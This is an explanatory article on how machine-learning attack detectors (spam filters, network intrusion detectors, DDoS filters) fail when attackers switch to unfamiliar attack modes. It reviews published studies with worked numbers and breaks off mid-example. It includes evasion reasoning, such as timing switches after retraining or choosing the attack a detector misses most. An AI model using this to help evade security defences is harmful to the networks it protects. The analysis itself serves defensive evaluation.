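# When attackers abruptly switch tactics: deployed classifiers pushed out of distribution

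## What an attack switch is and how its damage is measured

An attack detector is a program that sorts incoming data, such as network connections, web requests, program files or chatbot prompts, into legitimate and malicious. The builders of most modern detectors collect past examples, label each one, and use machine learning to fit a rule that separates the two groups. The rule tends to work on the kinds of attack in the collection. An attacker who abruptly switches to a different kind can get most of the new attacks past the detector until someone notices and repairs it.

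That abrupt move is an attack switch, a descriptive phrase used here because researchers have not settled on a name. Papers on the same problem use the terms abrupt or adversarial concept drift, profile switching, morphing attacks and source switches.

### From input to decision

A detector turns each raw input into features, which are numbers that describe it, such as how many packets a connection carries per second or which words an e-mail contains. A learned model combines the features into a score, and the detector raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) uses a linear spam filter, which is about the simplest case. Each word in the filter's vocabulary has a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of ordinary mail. The filter scores a message by adding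 a constant to the weights of the words it contains, and treats the message as legitimate if the score is below zero.

Recall is the share of attacks that a detector catches. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging an input tends to raise both, so neither figure means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random legitimate input, and 0.5 is chance. When recall collapses but the scores still rank attacks above legitimate inputs, recalibration may be enough, which moves the threshold without changing the model. If the scores no longer rank them correctly, the defender may need relearning, which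 changes the model using data from the new attacks.

Builders estimate these rates before deployment by setting aside part of their collection and testing on it. Biggio and colleagues point out that the standard procedures all resample one collection, so they assume that the data in operation will follow the same distribution. For that to hold, three things must stay fixed: the share of inputs that are malicious, what legitimate inputs look like, and what malicious inputs look like, which the attacker chooses. A tested recall of 0.98 therefore applies only to attacks from the same source as the test set and does not guarantee any minimum recall on other attacks. Inputs unlike the training data are called out of distribution, and the measured accuracy does not carry over to them.

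Their spam experiment suggests how wide the gap can be. They trained eight filters on 10,000 e-mails and tested them on the next 10,000. The eight performed so similarly on unaltered spam that a designer could have picked any of them. The researchers then inserted words typical of ordinary mail into each spam message and disguised words typical of spam. All of the spam got through once 30 to 50 words per message had been changed, depending on the filter. The simulated attacker knew every weight in the filter, so this is close to a worst case.

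### A simple model of switching

An attack mode is one recognisable way of attacking. For example, a SYN flood and a Slowloris attack can both put a web server out of action. A SYN flood sends huge numbers of connection requests. In a Slowloris attack, which *A Survey of Distributed Denial of Service Attacks and Defenses* (2020) describes, the attacker opens many connections and never completes the requests, until the server has no connections left for anyone else. A filter that detects floods by their packet rate has very little evidence of an attack when Slowloris begins.

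Mathematically, a mode is a probability distribution over the inputs that reach the detector. The simplest model keeps this distribution constant between switches. Write τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on for the times at which the attacker enters each mode, and P₁, P₂, P₃ for the modes. Then

P(input x | attack, time t) = Pₖ(x), for τₖ ≤ t < τₖ₊₁

while the distribution of legitimate inputs and the share of attacks stay as they were. The dwell time is how long the attacker stays in one mode, τₖ₊₁ − τₖ.

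Concept drift is the usual name in machine learning for a change over time in the distribution that generates the data. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) treats a data stream as a series of stable stretches, each of some minimum length, with periods of change in between. A change counts as abrupt if its period is no longer than a limit δ, which the paper leaves open because it depends on the application. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) in effect sets δ to zero, so that one distribution holds up to an instant and another holds from then on. For attack detection, it seems most useful to set δ relative to how often the defender updates. A change that takes two days is abrupt for a team that ships updates every week and slow for a filter that relearns every few minutes.

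Unlike the attackers in the model, real attackers run several modes at once and change their volume along with their methods. A mixture of modes in fixed proportions can still be modeled as a single mode.

The likely damage from a switch depends a good deal on which attack modes are in the training or calibration data. A known-to-known switch is between two modes that the data contain, while a known-to-unknown switch is to a mode that they lack. Webb and colleagues give the example of a new form of fraud, which changes what a detector has to learn about one kind of case while older frauds continue unchanged.

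Known-to-known switches can still lower recall, because overall recall is an average weighted by how common each attack mode was in the test set. Suppose nine tenths of the test attacks belong to mode A, with a recall of 0.99, and one tenth to mode B, with a recall of 0.60. Overall recall is then 0.95. If the attacker switches entirely to B, recall falls to 0.60, even though the attacks are not new. Reporting recall for each mode would have shown this risk in advance.

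### Changes that resemble a switch

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) separates gradual drift, in which inputs from the old and new distributions arrive intermixed and the share of new ones rises, from incremental drift, in which the data pass through intermediate forms. Gradual drift gives the defender a period, absent in a switch, when examples of the new behaviour are already arriving but most attacks are still of the old, catchable kind. The term "concept shift" is ambiguous in this literature. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview, lists it as a synonym both for sudden drift and for a change of any speed in the relation between inputs and labels.

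The word changes in the spam experiment are perturbations, in which the attacker keeps the original message and edits it until its score falls below the threshold. A switch replaces the whole population of attacks, and the attacker need not know anything about the detector. The two can overlap, because an attacker who applies the same edit to every message has in effect created a new mode. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three features of adversarial drift: only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on the deployed classifier, which the attacker has probed, and the aim is to defeat that classifier. A switch always has the first feature and often has the other two, but they are not required, because an attacker may change tools for reasons unrelated to the detector.

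In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data a detector learns from, whereas a switch exploits a detector that has already been trained. Biggio and colleagues make this distinction but note that it blurs when the defender retrains on live traffic, because the attacker's traffic then becomes training data. Automatic retraining after a switch can therefore expose the detector to poisoning.

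A change in the share of attacks alone is easy to mistake for a failing detector. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. When half of the inputs are attacks, 99% of its alarms are correct, but when 1% are attacks, the same detector's alarms are only 49% correct. Prati and de Faria prove that recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the share of attacks, provided that the attacks and the legitimate inputs each keep their own distribution. Precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and the F1 score (which combines precision with recall) do depend on it, and accuracy usually does too. An alert based on any of these three metrics can therefore go off when only the share of attacks has changed.

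In a flash crowd, the legitimate traffic changes because many real users arrive at once, for instance during a major news event. False positives may jump while recall stays the same. Ihle, Zink and Menth (2026), in *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG*, still describe such surges as hard to distinguish from denial-of-service attacks. Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002), in *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, found usable differences in where the requests came from. They grouped client addresses by network and measured how many of the networks had sent requests to the site before the surge. The share was 42.7% in a flash crowd at a television show's site and 82.9% in one at a Chilean election site. For requests from machines infected with the Code Red worm, the share at four sites ranged from 0% to 14.3%.

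That evidence is thin because it comes from two flash crowds and worm traces of 28 to 192 requests, all from 1999 to 2001. The worm's traffic also wasn't disguised as a crowd. *A Survey of Distributed Denial of Service Attacks and Defenses* lists an attack with this disguise, in which many bots request ordinary content and are extremely hard to detect.

### Unfamiliar inputs and missed attacks

A classifier can correctly classify an out-of-distribution input. A new type of flood may have no precedent in the training data and still have a packet rate high enough for the old rule to flag it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that a monitor that rejects everything unfamiliar also rejects inputs the model would have handled correctly. The paper makes an exception for inputs from a class the model has no label for, since any answer the model gives will be wrong.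 This exception matters for a detector that names the type of attack. It does not apply to a detector with only two outputs, which can correctly label a new malware family "malicious".

Errors on familiar-looking inputs are more worrying. An attack that closely resembles legitimate traffic gets a low score and also passes any check for unfamiliarity. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting cyberattacks in network traffic, makes the general point that drift can invalidate the decision boundary without changing the observed distribution of the data.

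Sethi and Kantardzic describe the extreme case, in which an attacker has learned enough about the legitimate data to imitate it in every feature the detector uses. Retraining on the same features then achieves nothing, so the defenders have to find new ones. This is consistent with a theoretical result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) that error-free detection of out-of-distribution inputs is impossible in general when the old and new distributions overlap.

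Webb and colleagues measure the magnitude of a drift as the Hellinger distance between the distributions before and after it, a number from 0 to 1. A defender can estimate this distance for the inputs without labels, but it doesn't show how much damage a switch does. The damage depends on which side of the classifier's boundary the new attacks fall, so even a small switch can be ruinous, and a large one may do no harm. Sethi and Kantardzic blame this mismatch for the false alarms of methods that track only unlabelled data, and each false alarm wastes labelling effort. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises a similar mismatch in research on image classifiers, where the stated aim is to catch wrong predictions but the experiments score methods on catching outliers. Recall on the new mode, reported with the false-positive rate, is the measure that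 matters for an attack switch.

### The cost of a switch

A switch costs the defender the attacks that get through before the repair takes effect:

missed attacks = attack rate × (1 − recall), summed over the recovery time

If the rate or the recall varies, the sum is calculated minute by minute. It gives every attack equal weight, which is reasonable for flood traffic but poor for intrusions, where a single missed attack can cause all the damage. It also leaves out false positives, which need to be counted separately, particularly if the defender first responds to a switch by lowering the threshold.

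Recovery time runs from the switch until the detector performs acceptably again. It begins with the detection delay, which is the time or number of inputs between the switch and the alarm. Sequential change detection methods are designed to shorten this delay. Analysts then have to label examples of the new mode. After that, the detector has to be retrained or recalibrated, and the repaired version has to be rolled out wherever it runs.

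Published measurements of the separate parts are incomplete. *NOMAD* (2025) tests a system that chooses among classification models by their cost, using network-intrusion data. Its change detector fired within 150 to 250 events, and cost and quality took another 200 to 500 events to settle after retraining. The test involved a wrong estimate of the class proportions, not a new attack, so the figures illustrate the split but don't show how long repair takes after a real switch.

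*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) proposes that analysts label only the network flows that appear to have changed. In one enterprise network, 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows (about 3%) had shifted since the month before. Analysts would probably have to check more than that share, because the drift detector also flags unchanged flows by mistake. Its accuracy was 81% in the paper's test of local drift, where again few samples had changed, so most of its errors must have been false flags.

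Recall is hard to track during a switch, because computing it requires knowing which attacks the detector missed. Prati and de Faria analyse what happens when labels arrive late, or arrive only for inputs that the system's own decisions selected. A security team that inspects only alarms has the second problem. Every attack it confirms is one that the detector flagged, so the recall it computes is 1 however bad the switch is. Checking a small random sample of all traffic removes this bias but yields fewer labels.

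Smoothing also adds a lag. A running estimate with a memory of about 100 attacks takes 69 labelled attacks from the new mode to reflect half of a sudden drop. At a high attack rate, that many attacks arrive within seconds, but labelling them may take days.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an attacker sends 1,000 attacks a minute at a detector with a recall of 0.98. The attacker switches to a new mode, recall falls to 0.10, and the repair takes 30 minutes. The detector misses 27,000 of the 30,000 attacks in that half hour, compared with 600 if the attacker had not switched.

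If the attacker keeps switching to equally unfamiliar modes, and each repair returns recall to 0.95, a little below the original level, average recall depends on the dwell time. With a dwell time of 60 minutes, the detector spends half its time at 0.10 and half at 0.95, for an average of 0.525. With a dwell time of 30 minutes, the repair for each mode arrives just as the attacker abandons that mode, so average recall is 0.10.

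| Dwell time | Average recall | Attacks missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.10 | 1,296,000 |
| 60 minutes | 0.525 | 684,000 |
| 2 hours | 0.74 | 378,000 |
| 24 hours | 0.93 | 97,500 |

For any dwell time at least as long as the recovery time,

average recall = 0.95 − 0.85 × (recovery time ÷ dwell time)

The defender's recovery time and the time between switches affect average recall only through their ratio. If the defender cuts recovery to 15 minutes, average recall against the attacker who switches every 30 minutes rises back to 0.525. In this model, recall is already at its lowest once the attacker switches as fast as the defender recovers, so switching even faster gains the attacker nothing.

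The result depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker never runs out of equally unfamiliar modes. New modes take work to build or money to buy, and many attackers will go back to old ones. Suppose the detector retains what it has learned, so that recall stays at 0.95 whenever an old mode returns, and only a fraction q of switches are to a new mode. The loss term in the formula is then multiplied by q. If one switch in five is to a new mode, average recall is 0.865 at a dwell time of 60 minutes and 0.78 at 30 minutes. If the attacker has a fixed stock of modes, q approaches zero and the dwell time eventually stops affecting average recall.

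For that to work, the defender must finish learning a mode even after the attacker has left it, so a short visit has to yield enough examples. The defender must also learn the new mode without overwriting the old one. Webb and colleagues note that systems that adjust to a very brief change may lose accuracy afterwards if they cannot restore the earlier model. A detector that relearns only from the last hour of traffic can have the same problem on a larger scale. When it does, each return of an old mode is again a known-to-unknown switch and causes the full damage of one.

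## Intrusion detectors that meet an attack type missing from their training

Most network intrusion detectors that use machine learning work on flows. A flow is a record that summarises one connection by its duration, the number of packets and bytes in each direction, and statistics on packet sizes and timing. It leaves out the packets' contents, which keeps the record small and makes encryption less of an obstacle, but the detector has to distinguish attacks from legitimate connections using only these measurements.

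### A dataset with different attacks on different days

CIC-IDS2017 is a widely used public collection of labelled flows, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days on a controlled network. The institute ran different attacks on different days. Wednesday has denial-of-service attacks on web servers, from tools such as Hulk, GoldenEye and Slowloris, plus 11 flows of Heartbleed, an attack on encryption software. Friday has traffic from bots (infected machines that an attacker controls remotely), a port scan (probing machines for open services) and a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack (many machines flooding one target).

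Researchers usually shuffle such a dataset and split it at random, which puts flows from the same attack in both the training and test sets. They can instead test how a detector handles an abrupt switch by training it on some days and testing it on a day whose attacks are missing from the training data.

In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) tested their main model, a set of decision trees built with LightGBM, in two ways. With random splits, it had a recall of 0.998 and a false-positive rate of 0.001. They then trained it on data from Monday to Thursday and tested it on data from Friday.

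The Friday test isolates the effect of new attacks fairly well, because the legitimate traffic seems to have changed little. The model wrongly flagged only about 2 in 10,000 legitimate flows that day. Some of the attacks were newer to the model than others. The training days include denial-of-service attacks, which are related to Friday's DDoS attack, but no bot traffic.

The starting level of 0.998 is somewhat suspect. Bouke and colleagues cite an audit by Engelen and colleagues, who found labelling errors in the dataset and some attack types that a single feature is enough to identify, such as a flow duration of zero. Part of the fall on a new day may therefore be due to the familiar attacks being easy to detect.

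### The Friday replay

For the main experiment, Bouke and colleagues trained the model on 150,000 flows from Monday to Thursday. They then replayed all 703,000 Friday flows in time order without giving the model labels, retraining it or changing its threshold. Afterwards, they computed the results in 20 equal windows of about 35,000 flows.

The researchers compared three sets of features. The conventional set contains the usual flow statistics. The entropy set, which they propose, measures how much a flow's packet sizes, timing and control flags vary. The third set combines the two.

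With the conventional and combined sets, recall fell to 0.08, although the detector still scored a random Friday attack above a random legitimate flow about 85% of the time (AUC 0.84 and 0.86). With the entropy set alone, recall was 0.18, but AUC was only 0.65 and the detector wrongly flagged 2.2% of legitimate flows.

Recall was worse than the average in six consecutive windows, never rising above 0.005 even though attacks made up between 46% and 99% of all flows. Even in a window made up almost entirely of attacks, the detector would have flagged fewer than 200 of them, so a security team that watched only the alarms would have thought this was a quiet period.

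In the next six windows, recall with the conventional and combined sets was between 0.10 and 0.25. Bouke and colleagues attribute the first stretch to the DDoS attack and the second to the port scan. Their results by attack type, from a sample of the same day, contradict this, with recall of 0.182 for the DDoS attack, 0.001 for the port scan and zero for the bots. The two accounts would agree if the labels on the windows were swapped. In either case, one of Friday's two large attacks went almost entirely undetected throughout.

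In a separate test, the researchers removed two attack families from the training data, the bots and "infiltration", an intrusion that resembles ordinary web sessions. They tested two kinds of tree model, each with all three feature sets, on 159 flows from these families and 182,177 legitimate flows. None of the models detected any of the attacks.

The F1 score, averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size, still stayed above 0.97. A program that never raised an alarm would have scored 0.9987 on this test, slightly better than any of the trained models. The test had 157 bot flows and only two infiltration flows, so the result is strong evidence about this one botnet but weak evidence about unseen attack families in general.

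### Threshold failure and ranking failure

Two failures can cause a recall near zero, and they need different repairs. In the invented example below, a detector flags every input that scores at least 0.50. Four legitimate inputs score 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.20.

| Attacks | Scores | Recall at 0.50 | AUC | Legitimate inputs flagged once the threshold is low enough to catch three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
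| Old mode | 0.90, 0.93, 0.97, 0.99 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | none, no change needed |
| New mode, threshold failure | 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0 of 4 | 0.94 | 0 of 4 |
| New mode, ranking failure | 0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.10 | 0 of 4 | 0.38 | 3 of 4 |

In a threshold failure, the detector still ranks most attacks above legitimate inputs, so recalibrating the threshold works. A threshold of 0.30, for example, catches three of the four attacks and flags no legitimate inputs. In a ranking failure, any threshold that catches most of the attacks also flags most of the legitimate inputs. The defender then needs new information, such as labelled examples of the new attack type or features the detector previously lacked.

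The Friday replay looks like a threshold failure because its AUC was about 0.85, but choosing a new threshold on the training data did not help. Bouke and colleagues chose the one that maximised recall minus the false-positive rate. For the combined features, it was 0.705, higher than the default of 0.5, and recall stayed at 0.08.

A threshold tuned on the old attacks ends up high because those attacks have high scores. Useful recalibration needs data from after the switch, and a few labelled attacks of the new type would be enough. Without them, the defender can lower the threshold until false alarms on recent, probably legitimate traffic reach the most that the team can handle.

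It is also unclear how much a well-chosen threshold would have recovered, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody could use. Suppose every new attack scored higher than 84% of legitimate flows and lower than the other 16%. AUC would be 0.84, but recall would be zero at any threshold with a false-positive rate under 16%. For a network with millions of flows a day, recall matters only at false-positive rates well below 1%.

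Bouke and colleagues also trained a model on the entropy features of CIC-IDS2017 and applied it to CIC-IDS2018, a later dataset in the same format. Recall was 0.06, and AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance, so the failure seems to be almost entirely one of ranking.

The type of failure depends on the model as well as the attack. LightGBM and a random forest (another method that combines many decision trees) both had a recall of zero on the unseen bot and infiltration flows with the conventional features, but LightGBM had an AUC of 0.76 and the random forest had 0.43.

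### The Wednesday test

*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (Isidoro Román, 2026) describes an open-source intrusion detector for hospitals, schools and other organisations with small budgets. Román trained one of its models, again a set of decision trees (built with XGBoost), on the Tuesday, Thursday and Friday data from CIC-IDS2017, setting aside a fifth of it to choose the threshold. He used the Wednesday data only once, for the final test, which rules out tuning on the test data, a common flaw in such studies.

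On held-out data from the training days, the detector had a precision of 0.995 and a recall of 0.982. On Wednesday's data, precision was 0.987 but recall was only 0.024, meaning the detector caught roughly 6,000 of 252,672 attacks.

Precision was high partly because attacks made up 36% of that day's flows. If they had made up 1%, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of about 57%.

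Isidoro Román then tried other thresholds on the Wednesday data:

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 (chosen on the training days) | 0.024 | 0.987 | 12 |
| 0.50 | 0.055 | 0.951 | 88 |
| 0.10 | 0.202 | 0.776 | 1,841 |
| 0.01 | 0.559 | 0.798 | 4,478 |

As in the Friday replay, calibrating on the old attacks raised the threshold. Recall fell from 0.055 at the usual threshold of 0.50 to 0.024 at the calibrated one.

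Hulk made up 91.5% of Wednesday's attacks, and its flows had a median score of 0.0165. No workable threshold distinguishes these flows from benign traffic, as Isidoro Román says, but the scores do carry some information. At a threshold of 0.01, the detector flags 56% of the attacks and about 8% of the legitimate flows (the second figure is inferred from the reported ones). Joining the four points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of roughly 0.74.

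Wednesday falls between the two failures. The ranking is partly preserved, but only in a range of scores where using it produces thousands of false alarms an hour, so in practice this defender needs new data.

He also argues that the day structure prevents any supervised classifier trained on the other days from generalising to Wednesday. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one model. In the Friday test of Bouke and colleagues, a random forest caught 28% of the attacks and LightGBM caught 8%, with the same training data and features. Results from a detector called Tanchun, described below, suggest that the choice of features can matter far more than the choice of model.

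### Attacks generated to look normal

Only a few attack types have public recordings, so some researchers generate new ones. *Diff-DDoS* (Hussain, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks on a mobile phone network. Its data are records of phone activity in Milan rather than flows. Each input is a grid of 81 areas, with each area's total text messages, calls and internet activity over ten minutes. The detector is a neural network that has to identify the areas under attack.

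The first set of attacks was crude. The researchers took ordinary grids and, in 40 areas, multiplied text messages by 169.5 or internet activity by 43.3, or cut calls to zero. A fourth, "blended" scenario made all three changes at once. The detector had an F1 score of nearly 100% when trained and tested on these attacks.

For the second set, the researchers trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on normal records only. They then altered its output mildly, multiplying text messages or internet activity by 2 to 5, or reducing calls to 30–70% of their original level. These records differed from normal traffic by 0.6 to 3.5 standard deviations, compared with up to 172 for the crude attacks.

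The detector failed on most of them. The researchers then retrained it in three rounds. In each round, they generated 100 new attacks per scenario, steered towards scores that the current detector would not flag, and added them to the training data. The table gives F1 scores in percent for ResNet50, the larger of the two networks they tried, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Scenario | Crude attacks | Generated attacks | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
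|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message flood | 100 | 0 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| Call suppression | 99.7 | 7.6 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Internet flood | 99.6 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended | 100 | 0 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 92.8 |

Results on the text-message flood stayed below 10% because the decision threshold was too high. The retrained ResNet50 scored every attacked area above every unattacked one, but the scores were low. Hussain and colleagues used half of the generated attack grids, with their labels, to choose a new threshold of 0.05. On the other half, this raised F1 from 4.8% to 99.6%.

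That number probably overstates how well the repair works. Every grid in this test contained an attack, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the low threshold would cause when there is no attack. The attacks also appear to hit the same 40 areas in every grid, so the network may have learned the locations rather than the signs of an attack.

The same switch caused the other failure in the smaller network. Before retraining, both networks had an F1 score of zero on the generated text-message flood. ResNet50's AUC was at least 0.90 across the scenarios, but the smaller network's was 0.43 on the flood. Neither a new threshold nor heavier penalties for missed attacks raised the smaller network's F1 much above 12%.

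Retraining can also make detection worse. The smaller network's F1 on call suppression fell from 52.6% before the first round of retraining to 9.7% after the third. Hussain and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the generated samples. After retraining for the internet flood, ResNet50 still caught every attacked area in the old, crude version of that attack, but about half of the areas it flagged were normal.

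Synthetic attacks are useful for showing that a test is too easy. A detector that scores 100% on a 170-fold increase and zero on a two- to fivefold one has learned to detect only very large increases, so its perfect score is little evidence that it can detect subtler attacks. Synthetic attacks also provide labels where real ones don't exist. According to Hussain and colleagues, there is no public dataset of labelled attacks at this level of a phone network.

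They can't establish that real attackers would send such traffic, or that it would do any damage. An attack mild enough to pass for normal activity may be too weak to overload a network.

The same generator made both the retraining attacks and the test attacks, with different steering, so after the first round the test attacks are close to a mode the detector has already seen. The recovery figures therefore measure how well the detector relearns from plenty of labelled examples, not how well it would handle the next unfamiliar attack.

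### Features that carry over between attack tools

If new attacks share some behaviour with old ones, a detector built on that behaviour should lose less performance when attackers switch tactics. *Tanchun* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on attacks that overload web servers with requests or connections. Individual flows from these attacks often look legitimate because each one can be an ordinary request.

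The Tanchun system groups all the flows between one client and one server and describes them second by second as a 15-second sequence. During training, it rates each sequence as low, medium or high on seven attributes, such as how intensively the client sends requests, how regular the timing is, and how similar the flows are in size. Training moves sequences with the same ratings closer together in the network's internal representation. The deployed detector does not need the ratings.

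The reasoning is that a new tool changes the raw numbers more than the ratings. Li and colleagues checked this with simpler ratings on two real attack traces, one over plain HTTP and one encrypted. The raw features differed by 227% on average, but at least three of the four ratings stayed the same in 63.5% of comparisons. This stability helps, though two or more ratings changed in the remaining 36.5%.

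In the main test of a switch, each detector was trained on traffic from one of four attack tools in CIC-IDS2018 (LOIC, HOIC, GoldenEye and Slowloris) and tested on the other three. Tanchun's average F1 was 0.955, compared with 0.871 for the same neural network without the attribute ratings and 0.075 for a tree model that processes one flow at a time. The tree model had scored 0.970 on familiar attacks from the same dataset.

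Most of the gain seems to come from looking at a client's behaviour over time. When Li and colleagues removed the second-by-second sequence and kept only totals for the whole period, F1 fell to 0.292.

This is good evidence that better features can prevent much of the damage when attackers switch tools, and it undercuts the claim that a detector can't generalise to GoldenEye or Slowloris without having seen them. But all four tools attack web servers by making automated requests or connections, and the researchers chose the seven attributes with such attacks in mind. A bot that contacts its controller once an hour has little in common with these attacks. Tanchun reduces the number of switches that count as known-to-unknown but doesn't solve the problem for those that remain.

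Li and colleagues also used five real attack traces from a commercial DDoS filtering system. When they trained the detector on one trace and tested it on the others, F1 was close to or above 0.90 for most pairs. However, the legitimate traffic came from a university's web servers, so the detector may have benefited from differences between the two networks that are unrelated to attacks.

### Boundaries that follow the traffic

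*IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires no examples of attacks. It learns what normal use of each service looks like on the network where it runs, and flags whatever deviates.

IDSMorph uses a neural network, trained in advance on a day of internet backbone traffic, to turn each flow into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar flows. For each service, it groups recent embeddings into clusters and treats the centre of the largest cluster as normal. It does the same for similar services on other servers, for the clients of one service, and for the behaviour of clients across all services. It raises an alarm if a flow or its client is too far from any of these four centres.

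The centres have to move as legitimate traffic changes, but they shouldn't jump at every fluctuation. In each time window, IDSMorph calculates a new centre and runs a statistical test on the series of past centres with the new one added. If the series still varies around a stable level, the system treats the difference as noise and estimates the centre from its history. Otherwise it adopts the new centre. This detects shifts and adapts to them in one step, without labels or retraining the neural network.

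Moving IDSMorph to another network reduced its F1 by at most 0.12 points out of 100, while earlier detectors lost an average of 55.43 points. Over continuous observation periods, IDSMorph lost about one point, while earlier detectors lost 33.13 even with periodic fine-tuning. These comparisons largely test how detectors handle changes in legitimate traffic, since normal traffic differs between networks.

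A month-long deployment of IDSMorph more closely resembled an attacker switching tactics. A red team (security staff who play the attacker) chose the attacks and their timing without telling the defenders. The attacks included slow contact with a remote controller and data theft over encrypted connections. IDSMorph's F1 score was 0.9999. When the researchers mixed in backbone traffic as noise, its score stayed above 0.99, while the other detectors' scores fell below 0.05.

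Fu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the devices. Their approach also relies on most traffic being legitimate, which may not be true during a flood. In six windows of the Friday replay, attacks made up between 46% and 99% of flows. In such a period, the largest cluster for the targeted service could be attack traffic, and the update rule might accept it as the new normal. The comparison with similar services on other servers offers some protection, as long as most traffic there is still legitimate.

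Fu and colleagues report an AUC of 1.0000 for IDSMorph on floods in CIC-IDS2017. This is surprising because the dataset has known labelling errors, and an accurate detector should sometimes disagree with the wrong labels. Unless they used a corrected version of the dataset, the near-perfect scores need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

### What a recording leaves out

The Friday and Wednesday tests measure how far recall falls but not how long it stays down, because the models are frozen and nobody responds. Detection delay and recovery time are therefore undefined in these experiments, and the institute's schedule alone determines dwell time.

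Attackers in recorded data also can't choose their attacks based on what the detector misses. Averages over unseen attacks are a reasonable guide if the next attack is more or less random. But an attacker who can test several attacks against the detector will use the one that works best, so the figure that matters is the lowest recall among the attacks that would serve the purpose. On Friday, recall by attack type ranged from zero to 0.182. These attacks aren't interchangeable, since a port scan won't take a website offline, but an attacker who wants to overload a web server can choose from at least the four tools in the Tanchun test. Tanchun's main competitor averaged a respectable 0.871 but failed outright on three of the twelve combinations of training and test tool.

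A real attacker can also choose when to switch tactics. He can wait for a holiday, or for a surge of legitimate visitors that makes the security team reluctant to lower the detector's threshold. He can switch just after the defender retrains the detector, or return to an old attack once the detector has adapted to the new one.

Tests on recorded traffic can also overstate the problem. Splitting a recording by day forces a complete change of attack after the detector has trained on only a few days of traffic from one test network. Many real attackers keep using whatever still works, and commercial detectors have usually been trained on much broader data.

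Of these five studies, only the IDSMorph deployment had people deciding when to attack, and it covers one network for one month. With little extra work, researchers could use the existing recordings to estimate recovery time and the worst sequence of attacks. They could splice the attacks into the background traffic in random order, vary the time between switches, and let the detector retrain with a realistic delay for labels. The attacker would still be unable to react to the defender. Testing that requires either a live opponent or a simulated one that adapts.

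## Denial-of-service filters that relearn during the attack

A filter that protects a server from a flood can keep learning during the attack, unlike the frozen detectors in the Friday and Wednesday tests. The flood supplies thousands of new examples every second, and the filter can learn from them within minutes. In *On the Effectiveness of DDoS Attacks on Statistical Filtering* (2005), Li, Chang and Chan found that if the attacker keeps changing the traffic, such a filter can do much worse than one that never learns.

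### Choosing which packets to drop

In their model, the filter stands between the internet and the server. During a flood, more packets arrive than the server can handle. The filter has to drop most of them in any case, and it can only choose which ones. It decides by a packet's feature, which is a combination of header fields such as size, protocol and source network. Three quantities describe each feature s:

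- Q(s) is the share of legitimate packets that have the feature. The filter measures it in quiet periods.
- A(s) is the share of attack packets that have the feature. The filter has to guess or learn it.
- D(s) is the probability that the filter lets such a packet through. These probabilities make up the filter's policy.

Dropping a packet counts as flagging it, so the false-positive rate is 1 − Σ Q(s)D(s). The share of attack packets the filter lets through is Σ A(s)D(s), or one minus recall. Li, Chang and Chan call the sum of these two error rates the effectiveness of the attack. Dropping packets at random gives a sum of 1, whatever the fraction dropped, so a filter with a sum above 1 is doing worse than chance.

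If A is known and neither side changes its behaviour, the best policy is to rank the features by A(s)/Q(s), which is high for features that are common in the attack and rare in legitimate traffic. The filter blocks features from the top of the list until the remaining traffic fits the server's capacity. For the last feature it needs to block, it lets a fraction of the packets through. This frees the most capacity for each legitimate packet lost.

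The same policy is best whether the defender cares more about serving users or about stopping attack packets. Because capacity is fixed, every legitimate packet the filter drops makes room for an attack packet, so the two errors increase and decrease together.

A static filter's performance depends on its guess about A. Li, Chang and Chan simulated this, using a 15-minute recording from a trans-Pacific link as the legitimate traffic. The simulated attacker had only a 10-minute recording from a router in Indianapolis, which gave it a rough idea of what normal packets look like. Attack packets arrived at ten times the normal rate, and the server could accept twice the normal rate.

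The filter dropped almost no legitimate packets when it was based on a correct assumption about the attackers' header values. When it was based on the assumption that the values would be random, but the attack used more realistic ones, it dropped between 5% and 8%. When it was based on the more sophisticated assumption that attackers would use common header values, but the values were random, it dropped almost half.

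Keeping the filter's policy secret also matters. Any policy that favours some packets over others can do worse than random dropping if the attacker knows it, because the attacker can then send the favoured kind.

### An example with three packet sizes

In an invented example, a server can handle 600 packets a second. It receives 300 legitimate packets a second, of which 100 are small, 100 medium and 100 large. An attacker adds 2,700 small packets a second.

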